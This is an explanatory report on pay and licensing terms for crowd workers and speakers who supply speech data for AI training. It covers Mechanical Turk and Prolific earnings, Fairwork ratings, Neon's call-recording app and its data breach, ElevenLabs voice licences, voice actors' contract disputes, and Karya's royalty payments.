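Prolific, a site for finding research participants, also charges a fee on top of participants' pay. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, the fee is a third of that pay for universities and non-profits and about 43 percent for companies. Of every $100 a company spends there, participants receive about $70.

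### Why pay stays low

A client who posts an English transcription task can often accept workers from dozens of countries, so anyone who refuses the pay offered is easy to replace. In its latest ratings of online work platforms, Fairwork (2025) describes an oversupply of labour that pushes workers to accept lower fees and tighter deadlines. One worker in Australia complained of "high competition driving down rates".

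Workers also have little chance to bargain, because tasks are posted at a fixed price. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, point out that ratings on such sites favour clients. Clients could see a worker's approval rate, but workers had no official way to learn which clients rejected good work. Workers relied instead on outside tools such as Turkopticon, which the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built to let workers review clients. Most platforms treat workers as self-employed, so minimum-wage law usually doesn't limit how low the price can go.

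Workers also spend unpaid time competing for tasks. Fairwork interviewed a worker in Peru, whom it calls Alejandra, who labelled data through the platform Appen. She would receive an alert about new tasks, open her computer and find that other people had already taken them. She aimed to earn $10 to $15 in a day of six to nine hours, or $1.11 to $2.50 an hour, but on some days she made only $1 or $3.

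Workers may accept low prices only because their other options are worse, so their acceptance is weak evidence that the prices are fair. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) disagrees with the common defence that nobody has to accept low prices. Kauffman turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015, when a serious illness made it necessary to work from home, and relied on it as a full-time job with "no meaningful choice". Other workers had better options and used the site for spare cash.

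### What Mechanical Turk workers earned

Hara and colleagues used a browser extension that recorded when workers accepted each task and when they submitted or returned it. Between September 2014 and January 2017 it logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 people who had chosen to install it. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and only about 4 percent averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

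Yet the average client paid $11.58 an hour. Both figures can be right because some of the lowest-paying clients posted far more work than the rest. One client accounted for more than 400,000 of the logged tasks, while the median client posted six. A university lab could therefore pay well on Mechanical Turk and make almost no difference to what a typical worker earned.

Transcription was among the worst-paid work. Transcribing data paid a median of $1.24 an hour and transcribing images $1.13, compared with $10.30 for evaluating videos. Audio transcription belonged to the same broad category as the other transcription tasks, and the median for that category was $1.26.

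Workers were not paid for the tasks they returned, which made up about 13 percent of tasks but nearly a third of all recorded task time. That share probably overstates the unpaid time, because workers often accepted several tasks at once to stop others from taking them, and the logs recorded time separately for each. When Hara and colleagues counted overlapping time only once, the total fell from about 144,000 hours to 98,400. By that method the median worker earned $2.11 an hour, still less than a third of the minimum wage.

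Clients rejected only 0.6 percent of the tasks whose outcome the extension recorded. This figure may understate the harm to workers, because a low approval rate shut them out of later tasks. Some workers probably returned tasks they were unsure about rather than risk rejection.

Most people in the study were casual users. The median worker logged about six hours in total, so the median wage is a poor guide to what full-time workers like Kauffman earned.

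*Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) examined unpaid time more closely, using a browser extension that tracked 100 Mechanical Turk workers for a week. The extension recorded the 40,903 tasks they completed and the time they spent searching for work, messaging clients and checking payments. This unpaid work took up a third of their time and reduced their median pay from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. The largest part of it concerned payments, especially tasks that timed out before the worker could submit them, followed by watching for new work. The study deliberately excluded breaks and time spent reading instructions, so the true share may be higher.

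Newer evidence comes mainly from surveys, which depend on workers' memory and don't give a comparable hourly wage. Fairwork (2022) surveyed 613 workers in 84 countries, who reported spending an average of more than 8.5 hours a week on unpaid tasks. In its latest survey, of 776 workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025, 31 percent said they had gone unpaid for some work and 38 percent said they had been paid late. Fairwork does not claim that these samples are representative.

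In the Communications Workers of America survey of US data workers, 26 percent spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks. For someone with the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours would reduce effective pay from $15 to $11.76 an hour. The respondents worked for contractors to large technology companies, so the survey doesn't measure pay on microtask sites.

### Fairwork's minimum-wage test

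Fairwork scores platforms out of ten and gives two of the points for pay. A platform earns the first if it guarantees on-time payment for all completed work. For the second, workers must earn at least their local minimum wage after costs such as platform fees. On piece-rate platforms, at least 85 percent of workers must earn this much. Before workers accept a task, the platform must also give them a reasonable estimate of how long it will take.

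Fairwork converts a minimum wage into a price per task by dividing the number of tasks an average worker completes in an hour by 1.2, then dividing the minimum wage by the result. The 1.2 comes from British government guidance and allows for less experienced workers. If the minimum wage is $6 an hour and an average validator checks 60 clips an hour, the adjusted rate is 50 clips an hour, so the fair price is 12 cents a clip instead of 10. The formula doesn't include time spent looking for work, so a platform could pay this price and still leave people below the minimum wage over a whole day.

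| Ratings | Platforms assessed | Platforms that received the minimum-wage point |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 | None |
| 2023 | 15 | ComeUp, Terawork |
| 2025 | 16 | ComeUp, Elharefa, Terawork, Translated |

A platform without the point hasn't necessarily underpaid anyone, because Fairwork withholds the point when it can't find evidence that a platform meets the standard. A company that ignores Fairwork's questions may miss out even if it pays well. In 2025, for example, Appen supplied evidence of a minimum-wage policy but could not receive the second pay point because it lacked the first. Mechanical Turk scored zero out of ten that year, but the proof that its workers earned too little comes from the logs.

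Having the point doesn't prove that workers earn the minimum wage either, because Fairwork accepts a written policy in place of earnings data. Terawork's policy lets workers report clients who offer less than the local minimum and penalises those clients. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, added a minimum-wage rule to its terms while working with Fairwork. Fairwork says someone still needs to check how the new terms work in practice. Translated, an Italian translation company, had no formal policy but provided evidence that most of its translators earned more than their local minimum.

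The rise from none to four is encouraging, but the ratings aren't directly comparable because Fairwork revised its standards in 2024 and the list of platforms changed. Fairwork (2023) reported that microtask platforms were among that year's lowest scorers. In 2025, the four platforms that earned the minimum-wage point all offered freelance or translation work, while Appen, Clickworker, Microworkers, Remotasks and Mechanical Turk did not earn it. A client looking for people to validate short clips therefore can't rely on Fairwork's ratings to find a microtask site with proven minimum-wage pay, and has to check the pay independently.

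### Prolific's floor of $8 an hour

Prolific refuses studies that offer less than £6 or $8 an hour and recommends at least £9 or $12. The current minimum dates from April 2022, when Prolific raised it from $6.50, the first increase since 2014 (Haycraft Mee, 2022).

Prolific's minimum hourly pay is the same wherever the participant lives. The dollar rate is slightly above the US federal minimum wage but less than half of California's $16.90, and the £6 rate is less than half of Britain's adult minimum wage. This may be why Prolific received Fairwork's first pay point in 2025 but not the second, although Fairwork doesn't give a reason.

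To check that a study meets its minimum hourly rate, Prolific uses the median time participants took instead of the client's estimate. If a client offers £2 for a 20-minute study, the advertised rate is £6 an hour. If the median participant needs 40 minutes, the real rate is £3 an hour, and Prolific tells the client to pay everyone the difference. It suspends clients who refuse. Bonuses and prize draws don't count towards the minimum.

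Using the median prevents a few people who left the page open from distorting the result. It also means that up to half of the participants can take long enough to earn less than $8 an hour without triggering a correction.

Participants can also receive little or no pay for some of their time. Prolific says that someone who answers a few questions and then turns out not to qualify must receive at least $0.14, which is 63 seconds' pay at $8 an hour. People who return a study or run out of time receive nothing unless the client chooses to pay them.

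For *SpeechSplice*, Kurihara, Ukita and colleagues (2026) paid listeners more than the minimum to judge a method for correcting how AI voices pronounce words. In one study, 20 native speakers each of English, Chinese and Japanese heard pairs of clips and chose the one that contained the right word. In another, 20 per language rated how natural the speech sounded. The researchers recruited the English and Chinese speakers on Prolific and paid them more than $8 an hour, based on the time they actually took. They recruited the Japanese speakers on Lancers, a Japanese crowd-work site, and paid them more than ¥2,452 an hour, over twice Tokyo's minimum wage.

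The comparison with Tokyo's minimum wage is more informative because it uses a local benchmark. The English speakers lived in Britain or the United States, and a rate "above $8" doesn't show whether the British listeners earned at least the British minimum wage.

### How $8 an hour becomes $5.73

Suppose, using invented figures, that a worker completes twenty tasks in a week. Each pays $2 and takes her the advertised 15 minutes, a rate of $8 an hour. She also answers screening questions for fifteen other studies and doesn't qualify for any of them. Each screening takes two minutes and pays $0.14. She spends another 90 minutes searching and waiting, and one client rejects her work.

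| What the calculation includes | Total hours | Total earned | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty tasks of 15 minutes | 5.0 | $40.00 | $8.00 |
| Also fifteen failed screenings | 5.5 | $42.10 | $7.65 |
| Also searching and waiting | 7.0 | $42.10 | $6.01 |
| Also one rejected task | 7.0 | $40.10 | $5.73 |

Searching and waiting lower her hourly pay the most, although they take up only about a fifth of her week, a smaller share than the unpaid time Toxtli and colleagues measured. If she read more slowly and needed 18 minutes for each task, she would work eight hours and earn $5.01 an hour. Every client could still accurately report that the median participant earned $8.

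The rejection loses her $2 and lowers her approval rate. If these twenty tasks were her whole record, that rate would be exactly 95 percent. Kurihara and colleagues, like many clients, accepted only people with a rate of 95 percent or higher on Prolific, so one more rejection would exclude her from studies like theirs.

If all her clients had paid the recommended $12 an hour, or $3 a task, she would have averaged $8.44 an hour over the same seven hours. A client who wants people to take home $8 an hour therefore has to advertise considerably more than that.

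### Pay, fraud and data quality

Some clients worry that higher pay attracts people who lie about where they live. A rate that is ordinary in Ohio may be several times a normal wage in another country, which gives people there a reason to claim they live in Ohio. They might then take places meant for local participants. This matters a great deal for a speech project, because recordings of a dialect by people who don't speak it harm the dataset.

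But cutting the rate is a poor defence. If a task pays $3 an hour, few people in Ohio will want it, but it may still attract someone abroad who is willing to lie about her location, so low pay can increase the share of impostors. Turkopticon's *Fair payment*, a set of guidelines for researchers, says that if poor pay keeps large groups of workers away, the results no longer represent the population. It also says that clients who recruit worldwide "should pay the same wage in India as they do in Indiana".

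Studies disagree about whether better pay improves the work. In a Mechanical Turk experiment published in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that people did more tasks when the pay was higher but were no more accurate. Prolific cites a controlled study by Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), who recruited on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk. When they raised the pay, fewer people dropped out and data quality improved, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. Prolific has an interest in this conclusion, since its fee is a percentage of what participants receive.

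Both results could be true if pay mainly affects who takes part and who stays to the end. Prolific also summarises research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025), who found that the lowest rate people would accept was related to their attention span, demographics and economic preferences. They suggest paying about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for studies of 30 minutes to avoid a skewed sample, both well above Prolific's minimum rate.

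None of these experiments directly counted people who lied about where they lived or which language they spoke, so they don't rule out the risk that higher pay attracts more of them. But they give clients no good reason to lower pay as a precaution. Testing applicants' skills is more reliable. A project can pay each applicant for a two-minute test and have a native speaker listen to the recording, or ask would-be transcribers to type out a short clip.

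Some common checks on crowd workers may do little good. Workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) thought that minimum response times were biased and largely ineffective, as was requiring the "Master's" qualification, which Amazon gave to selected workers. Workers prefer fewer barriers, but their complaint about response times is plausible, because an experienced validator may recognise a bad clip within two seconds and be wrongly flagged as careless.

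### What a client can change

The client can start by timing the task in a small pilot, which Prolific recommends, and should base the price on the slower participants' times rather than the median. Higher pay adds little to the cost of a small study. For a 15-minute listening test with twenty people, a university would pay $53.33 at $8 an hour and $80 at $12, including Prolific's fee. The extra $26.67 is probably less than the cost of the time a researcher spends writing the instructions.

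The client can top up slow workers' pay afterwards, as a recording project can for slow speakers. On Prolific, clients can do this by sending bonuses to individuals. If the target is $12 an hour and someone spends 20 minutes on a test that pays $3, she should receive another $1. The client can set a maximum top-up to limit what anyone gains by deliberately working slowly.

Screening takes less of workers' time if the client uses facts the platform already has. Prolific has workers' answers about things like first language and country, and clients can filter by them at no extra charge, so people who don't qualify never have to start. If the client needs to ask more questions, it can pay workers for the time those questions take instead of paying the $0.14 minimum.

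Workers who fail at a task in good faith should be paid too. Ten English-speaking participants in *SpeechSplice* heard the wrong set of clips because the researchers made a set-up mistake. Kurihara and colleagues left their answers out of the results but paid all ten in full. Participants who misread unclear instructions or run out of time on a task that was longer than advertised should also be paid. Prolific's rules don't require payment for a timed-out submission, but the client can send a bonus. Clients should reject work only for clear bad faith, because rejection also damages the worker's record. Approving work promptly helps as well, since Prolific otherwise waits 21 days before paying automatically.

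A single client can reduce the time people spend searching for tasks, though not eliminate it, by offering longer runs of work. If one project gave the worker in the example all twenty tasks, she would have to qualify only once and would hardly need to search, so she would earn close to the advertised $8 an hour. This works well for validation and transcription, where practice makes people faster, but less well for listening tests, where researchers usually want new listeners.

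## Buying recordings through apps and voice marketplaces

A developer can buy speech from a company that has already gathered it instead of commissioning new recordings. Neon, the app that pays people for recordings of their phone calls, licenses the audio to AI developers. Its users sell licences rather than do commissioned work, so the price is per minute or per use and wage law usually doesn't apply.

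Some companies in this market are harder to classify. Babel Audio pairs strangers for recorded conversations and sells the recordings as training data. Its speakers follow guidelines and talk only because Babel pays them, so they are much closer to commissioned workers than to people selling recordings they already had.

### What a minute of speech sells for

Agarwal reported in The Guardian in March 2026 that Neon paid $0.50 a minute and that Luel, another company that buys speech, paid about $0.15. ElevenLabs, which makes speech synthesis software, paid a base fee of $0.02 a minute when customers used someone's cloned voice. Lapowsky reported in Bloomberg the same month that pay at Babel Audio started at $17 an hour.

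| Company | What the payment is for | Reported rate, March 2026 | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | Recorded phone calls | $0.50 a minute | $30 |
| Babel Audio | Recorded conversations with strangers | From $17 an hour | $17 |
| Luel | Recorded speech | About $0.15 a minute | $9 |
| ElevenLabs | Speech generated with a cloned voice | $0.02 a minute | $1.20 |

The ElevenLabs figure isn't comparable with the others because Neon, Luel and Babel pay for each minute a person records, while ElevenLabs pays for each minute of speech its customers generate. That can be many times the length of the original recording, or zero. For someone who recorded for one hour, customers would need to generate 25 hours of speech to match Neon's $30.

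Rates also change quickly. When Neon launched in September 2025, it paid 30 cents a minute for calls between two users and 15 cents for calls to anyone else, up to $30 a day, according to Engadget's *Viral app Neon vows to return*. Silencio, an app that collects sound from people's phones, pays users in a cryptocurrency token, so their hourly pay depends partly on the token's price when they sell it.

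Babel Audio's *English Conversation Partner for AI Training*, a job advertisement, offers $17.50 "per recorded hour" for 15-minute conversations, or about $4.38 each. This may not be the speaker's hourly wage, because the rate covers only recorded time. If she spends five unpaid minutes per conversation finding a partner, testing her microphone and agreeing on a topic, she earns $13.13 per hour of work. Just over half a minute of unpaid time per conversation would put her below California's minimum wage of $16.90. She also needs a computer, because Babel doesn't accept phones or tablets. Another Babel Audio advertisement offers $50 an hour for five-minute video conversations, but the same unpaid time per conversation would reduce that rate by a larger percentage.

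### Neon's security failure and return

Neon became the second most popular free app in Apple's US App Store within eight days of its launch. Soon afterwards, reporters at the news site TechCrunch found they could retrieve other users' recent call recordings by slightly changing a web address, according to heise online's *Bugging app Neon revealed everything*. The files opened in any browser without a password. Neon's servers also exposed transcripts, phone numbers and the amounts it had paid.

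Alex Kiam, Neon's founder, took the app offline. He told users that the company was adding "additional layers of security" but, according to heise online, didn't mention that their recordings had been exposed. Kiam later admitted that Neon had not done penetration testing, in which security experts try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. As Aiello reports in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (2026), Neon then hired outside experts, reviewed its code line by line and relaunched in early November 2025.

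In March 2026 Neon announced that it had raised more than $25 million in equity and credit. It had licensed over 400,000 hours of audio to five unnamed AI laboratories and made more than 100,000 payments to users. It had also begun selling recordings of video calls. FoxData's *Mobile App Reports* lists an update to the app on April 14, 2026, so the company was still maintaining it then.

The 400,000 hours may include the same recordings several times. For example, if Neon licensed the same 80,000 hours to all five laboratories, the total would be 400,000. Neon would collect five fees for each recording, but a caller paid only for the minutes she recorded would earn $30 an hour no matter how many times Neon licensed them.

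### The other person on the call

US federal law generally lets people record their own phone calls, but about a dozen states, including California, require everyone on a private call to consent. At launch, Neon dealt with this by recording only its user's side of a call unless the other person also used the app.

Recording only one side of a conversation can still reveal some of what the other person said. If a user asks, "So your biopsy is on Tuesday?", the recording reveals someone else's medical appointment, which software that removes names and phone numbers wouldn't necessarily remove. Aiello reports that TechCrunch also saw transcripts that seemed to come from covert recordings of in-person conversations. Payment by the minute gives people a reason to record others without their consent.

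Neon now says it records only when everyone on the call is a consenting user. This is a substantial improvement, since everyone recorded has an account and can be paid. But agreeing to an app's terms once is different from agreeing to sell a particular conversation months later.

The rule also gives users a reason to recruit the people they talk to most. Neon's App Store page advertises payment for calls with other users and a bonus for each successful referral. A mother might join because her daughter needs the money, even if she is reluctant to sell her own side of their calls. Neither of them can consent on behalf of other people they discuss, such as a neighbour.

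A developer buying such recordings should ask the app for proof that everyone heard on a call agreed to the sale, and should check a sample. It should also ask how people can withdraw and whether the app passes their requests on to buyers.

### What sellers agree to

Neon's launch terms, which TechCrunch quoted in September 2025, gave the company an exclusive, irrevocable and transferable licence to sell users' recordings. Users therefore couldn't sell the same call to anyone else or withdraw their permission later. Neon could also grant sublicences "through multiple tiers", so a buyer could pass a recording on to companies the user had never heard of. The licence covered derivative works, and the passage TechCrunch quoted didn't prohibit voice cloning. Neon has since rebuilt the app, so its current terms may differ.

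Neon promises to anonymise the recordings it sells, but its App Store page lists contact details and user content as data it may link to a person's identity. Both statements can be true, because Neon has to know whom to pay. A breach at Neon can still connect a voice with a phone number, as the one in 2025 did.

ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum*, last updated on March 6, 2026, lets people offer clones of their own voices to customers, who use them to generate speech. A seller can remove her voice at any time, but customers who have already added it to their accounts can keep using it until a notice period ends. Speech they generate before then remains available permanently.

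When a seller first shares her voice on ElevenLabs, she chooses how much notice she must give before withdrawing it. She can extend the notice period later but never shorten it. A longer period may earn her a higher rate, so ElevenLabs is in effect paying her to give up part of her right to withdraw. Sellers who are short of money have the most reason to accept, and they have to decide before they know how customers will use their voices.

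ElevenLabs sets the rate it pays sellers using factors such as the customer's subscription, and it does not guarantee its earnings estimates. Sellers receive nothing when customers on free plans use their voices. When businesses use a voice for automated conversations, ElevenLabs caps the payment at $0.01 a minute, half the reported base fee. It can suspend any seller's payments at its "sole discretion", and sellers give up any claim to other royalties as far as the law allows.

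ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* for users in Europe, dated July 2024, give the company an irrevocable but non-exclusive licence, so a seller can also license her voice elsewhere. ElevenLabs promises not to commercialise a voice on its own without permission, but it may use recordings to improve its services and develop new products. Users can opt out of having their recordings used to improve the services, though this doesn't undo earlier training. They can also ask the company to delete voice models made from their recordings.

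Sellers elsewhere may have weaker rights. Terms.Law's *What ElevenLabs's Terms Actually Say*, a secondary summary, describes the licence as perpetual and says ElevenLabs permanently keeps models made from recordings. The addendum, however, expressly preserves people's rights under data protection law. Illinois residents can't take part, presumably because the state lets people sue companies that collect voiceprints without written consent.

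A seller who cares how her voice clone is used is better off turning on ElevenLabs' optional moderation before anyone adds her voice, because if she turns it on later, it applies only to new customers. The setting checks customers' text for prohibited content, although ElevenLabs doesn't guarantee that it will catch everything.

### How voice actors lose control of recordings

Professional voice actors have dealt with licences for much longer than app users, but they still run into problems they didn't expect. For their PRAC3 study, Sharma and colleagues recruited 20 actors with 4 to 20 years of experience by email and interviewed each for about an hour. They asked how the actors found work, auditioned, signed contracts and delivered files, then sorted the answers into themes.

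Auditions were especially risky for actors, who send free samples to clients, some of them anonymous, and have no way to track how the samples are used. Sharma and colleagues list five participants who heard their audition recordings in released work. Some actors had tried putting beeps in their samples, but most rejected the idea because they might lose the job. Instead, they watched for warning signs, such as a request for an unusually long sample.

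Contracts caused larger losses. One participant had been the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. His contract paid him a fee for one session and a yearly sum for not working for competitors, and it covered any technology "now known or unknown, in perpetuity". His daughter and a friend told him that other companies were using his voice in commercials, explainer videos and a video game. He has since negotiated higher pay, but said that the assistant's female voice actor reportedly earned about $250,000 a year, far more than he did.

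He regretted not having a lawyer read the contract. Legal review might not have helped another participant, because the publisher signed an exhibit to the audiobook contract that allowed voice replication, and the actor never saw it. A third actor had a "No-AI" clause, but the game's developers never saw it and synthesised the voice.

The study's accounts of contracts are more persuasive than some of its other evidence, because the actors knew what they had signed and what the client had done. Its list of incidents repeats several under different headings and includes phone scams that participants feared rather than experienced. One actor heard a political advertisement that sounded like her, which doesn't prove that anyone had cloned her voice.

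### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sued the synthetic voice company Lovo in 2024. Clients on Fiverr, a freelancing site, had paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 to record scripts. According to their complaint, the clients said the recordings were for research or for testing radio scripts, but Lovo used them to clone the actors' voices and sold the clones under other names. Lehrman found out after hearing a voice like his own on a podcast.

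In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright in a recording protects the recorded sounds, not new speech in a similar voice. But he let the actors pursue claims for breach of contract and under New York laws on consumer protection and the commercial use of a person's voice. He did not decide whether their allegations were true.

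The ruling makes written limits on use more valuable. The contract claims relied partly on messages the clients had sent through Fiverr, so a seller should get the buyer's purpose in writing and keep the record. An actor in a state with no similar law on voices would depend even more on such messages.

### What unions have negotiated

Unions can negotiate terms that one actor couldn't get alone. The *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024), from the US performers' union SAG-AFTRA, covers actors whose cloned voices advertisers can use through the platform Narrativ. SAG-AFTRA said actors would set their own prices, at or above the union minimum for an audio commercial, and would have to consent to each advertisement. On ElevenLabs, by contrast, the company sets the rate and sellers don't approve individual uses.

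SAG-AFTRA's video game members also won protections after a strike that lasted almost a year. The contract they ratified in July 2025 requires employers to get performers' consent for digital replicas and disclose how they will use the replicas. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, which stops companies from using the replicas to replace them.

These agreements protect actors only on the jobs they cover, and very few of the actors in the PRAC3 study had union protection. Other actors attach a standard AI clause written by the National Association of Voice Actors, a US non-profit. The clause is free to add, but a client can refuse it. One actor's agent asked a television company to confirm that it wouldn't use a recording for AI. The company declined, and the actor turned down the job. Turning down a job is easier for actors who have other work.

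### An artist who earns over $4,500 a month

*A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) describes a much better outcome. Victoria Lynn Carroll, a 35-year-old voiceover artist, spent about a day recording each of two voice clones and some time editing. She now earns more than $4,500 a month from them and told Royle that she spends "zero hours" on the work.

The article doesn't give the rate she receives. At the base fee reported for ElevenLabs, earning $4,500 a month would require 225,000 minutes of generated speech. That is 3,750 hours, equivalent to about five streams of her voice running nonstop all month. A popular voice in an AI assistant could plausibly reach that, but there can't be many such voices.

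ElevenLabs' own figures also suggest that few sellers earn as much as Carroll. Its 2025 guide for people who want to sell their voices reported that voice actors had earned a combined $5 million in less than two years. That averages a little over $200,000 a month, enough to pay only about 50 people what Carroll earns. Split equally among 2,000 people, it would be roughly $100 a month each. Payments may have grown since then, and Carroll's clones may be on another platform, but a beginner shouldn't plan on an income like hers.

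Carroll was also unusually successful before she made the clones. She has ten years of full-time experience, and NBC DFW's earlier article *33-year-old brings in an average of $20,910 a month* reported that her voiceover income was more than four times what she now earns from the clones. Royle warns that ordinary people should expect to spend longer recording and earn much less.

Carroll told Royle that voiceover work had declined over the past few years and that income from AI had made up for the loss. She still fears training her own replacement, but AI voices were already appearing in videos, and she decided she would rather be paid for some of them.

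### Choice, income and competition

The best thing about these markets is that people can decide whether to take part and know the rate, as Neon users do, whereas someone whose podcast ends up in a scraped dataset receives no offer and no money. People can also earn from calls they would have made anyway, at times that suit them. Kiam argues that companies buy and sell people's data every day and that people should get "their fair share".

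The markets also weaken a common defence of scraping, that developers can't find enough willing speakers. Neon licensed its 400,000 hours within months of its first deal in January. Even if only 80,000 of those hours are distinct, that is about twice the size of Common Voice. The recordings are mostly useful to developers who want conversation in languages Neon's users speak, but a claim that conversational English can't be bought is now harder to defend, because other companies are buying it.

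But sellers have little idea what they are agreeing to. Neon's users don't know which five laboratories bought their calls, and a person offered $30 for an irrevocable licence can't judge whether it is worth $300. The people who most need the money are the most likely to sell their privacy. A paid market also doesn't stop developers from scraping other people's speech.

Voice marketplaces can also reduce the income of actors, including those who never join. Suppose a narrator charges $200 per finished hour, or $2,000 for a ten-hour audiobook. If a clone of her voice read the book instead, at two cents a minute, she would earn $12. She would need about 167 such books to make up for the lost job. A few popular narrators might manage that, but one who refused to be cloned would also lose the job and would receive nothing. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending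 Their Talents to AI* describes actors deciding whether to take such work in a profession where income already varies widely from month to month.

A developer can't fix that by paying one seller more, but it can buy on better terms than these apps usually offer. It can ask for a licence that ends after a set number of years, pay speakers again if it resells the recordings, and tell them who it is. It can also exclude voice cloning from the licence and make a separate offer for it.

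## Sharing later income and control with speakers

A company that owns a speech dataset can sell copies for years at almost no extra cost, while a speaker who accepted a single payment earns nothing from those sales. Nobody knows at the time of recording how often the data will sell, and if the payment turns out to have been too low, the company keeps the difference.

A larger first payment can be a better deal for the speaker than a share of later income, since someone with a debt to repay may prefer $20 today to a chance of $40 in five years. Later payments make the most sense when the speaker has already received a proper wage and the seller expects repeat sales.

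Besides making a single payment, projects can pay each speaker royalties, put licence fees into a fund for the language community, or give speakers a say over who may use the data. Having a say brings in no money by itself, but it may matter more than money to someone who would refuse certain buyers at any price.

### Karya's $5 an hour

Karya, the Indian data company that promises speakers royalties, began in 2017 as a project at Microsoft Research in Bengaluru, according to Microsoft. Manu Chopra, now its chief executive, told TIME in 2023 about an early visit to a labelling centre in Mumbai. Workers there earned 30 rupees an hour, less than $0.40, for data that sold for at least ten times as much. Karya became an independent non-profit in 2021. Microsoft owns no share of it but is a major client.

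Karya pays about $5 an hour for reading sentences aloud. NDTV reported in 2026 that Karya pays $10 an hour for harder tasks such as subtitling and up to $25 for the most technical ones. TIME describes $5 as nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, probably meaning the low national floor. Five dollars is about ₹455, or roughly five times Delhi's hourly minimum for unskilled work. One student TIME met earned ₹350 for a whole day in the fields, so Karya's rate is good by local standards.

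Karya pays speakers the basic rate within hours and a 50 percent bonus once their clips pass validation. A speaker whose clips fail thus seems to lose a third of her possible pay, rather than all of it as she would under a rate per validated hour. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher who uses Karya's data, told TIME that the data's error rate is typically below 1 percent. She isn't a neutral judge, because she also sits, unpaid, on Karya's oversight board.

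A good hourly rate doesn't guarantee much income. By January 2026, Karya had paid $3.2 million in wages and signed up 134,565 workers, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025). That is a mean of about $24 each, or less than five hours' work at $5 an hour. Karya's totals for July 2026, $4.42 million and more than 200,000 workers, give a mean of at most about $22. Some people may have signed up without doing any work, so active workers probably averaged more.

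The villagers TIME met had finished all the available tasks in about six hours and could earn just under $50 for them, including the bonus. Chopra said Karya was short of work rather than workers. At that time, none of its 30,000 workers had earned $1,500, the point at which Karya expected them to make way for others. By July 2026, at least one worker had earned $2,762. According to Karya, its top 1 percent of earners differ from the rest in their continuous access to work, not their education.

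The price is also low for wealthy clients. Even with the bonus, a speaker makes about $7.50 an hour, barely more than the US federal minimum wage and less than half of California's. The villagers' 1,287 tasks took about 17 seconds each. If each task produced six seconds of audio, an hour of speech would cost about $21 in wages, and a thousand hours would cost $21,000. A company of Microsoft's size could easily afford twice that. But Karya sells its data at the market rate, so it can't raise wages much unless clients agree to pay more.

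### Royalties that reached speakers

Karya says on its website that workers own their data and "earn royalties whenever it is used" (Karya). TIME describes a narrower arrangement. Whenever Karya resells a dataset, it divides all the revenue among the dataset's contributors according to the hours each worked.

By mid-2023 Karya had paid about 4,000 workers $116,000 in royalties, an average of $29 each. For a speaker earning $5 an hour, that is almost six hours' pay for no further work. Karya had paid nearly $800,000 in wages by then, so royalties added about 15 cents to each dollar of wages. These payments are the best available evidence that royalties from resale can reach ordinary speakers, although the royalty figure came from Chopra and TIME met nobody who had received a royalty.

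Karya's July 2026 figures give a total only for wages, so it is hard to tell whether royalties have since grown as fast. If they have, they now total about $640,000. Anyone who wants to cite Karya as proof that royalties work would need to ask it for the current royalty total and the number of people paid.

Other companies would struggle to copy Karya's promise to pass on all resale revenue. In 2023, grants covered the salaries of all 24 of Karya's full-time staff, and its for-profit arm had to donate any profits to its non-profit arm. A company that pays its staff from sales has to keep some of the revenue, so it should promise speakers a stated percentage of the sale price. A share of "profit" is worth much less to them, because the seller decides which costs to deduct.

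Royalties also depend on sales. Nearly 48,000 people earned wages for contributing to Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects that Karya worked on. The dataset is now free, so contributors can't expect royalties from it, however widely developers use it.

### A royalty after costs

In an invented example, 2,000 people recorded a dataset four years ago, each for the same length of time, and their contracts let them share 20 percent of any resale. To pay them, the seller has to find them, confirm their account details and send the money, which costs $3 a person, or $6,000 in all.

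| Resale price | Speakers' 20 percent | Left after tracing and payment | Each speaker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $5,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | $7 |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $94,000 | $47 |

If the speakers bear the cost of distributing the money, they get nothing unless the dataset sells for more than $30,000. If the seller covers that cost, each speaker receives $2.50, $10 or $50, depending on the sale price. At the lowest price, the seller would spend $6,000 to distribute $5,000. A sensible contract would make the seller cover the cost but let it hold small sums until they are worth distributing.

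Some speakers will have changed their phone numbers, moved or died. If the seller can't find 600 of them after the $100,000 sale, $4,200 goes unclaimed. The contract should specify what happens to that money. For example, the seller could hold it for three years and then give it to a community fund. If the seller may keep the money, it profits from keeping poor records.

A project that pays royalties also has to keep speakers' names and phone numbers for as long as the data is on sale, though it might otherwise delete them after the first payment. This makes it more important to store these details apart from the recordings.

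Paying a large group of speakers more at the start is often better than paying them royalties. Adding $10 to the first payment for each of 2,000 speakers would cost $20,000, the same as the royalty on a $100,000 resale, and nobody would need to trace the speakers. The seller would bear the risk that the resale never happens. Royalties suit small groups in which each person records a lot. If 40 people shared the same $20,000, each would get $500, and finding them all would cost $120.

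### Fees that pay for new recordings

A seller can avoid tracing individuals by putting the income into a fund for the whole language community. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence that works this way, written for ten hours of isiXhosa, a South African language, read by eight people. Anyone may use the recordings for research free of charge. Companies need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the licensors waive for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African.

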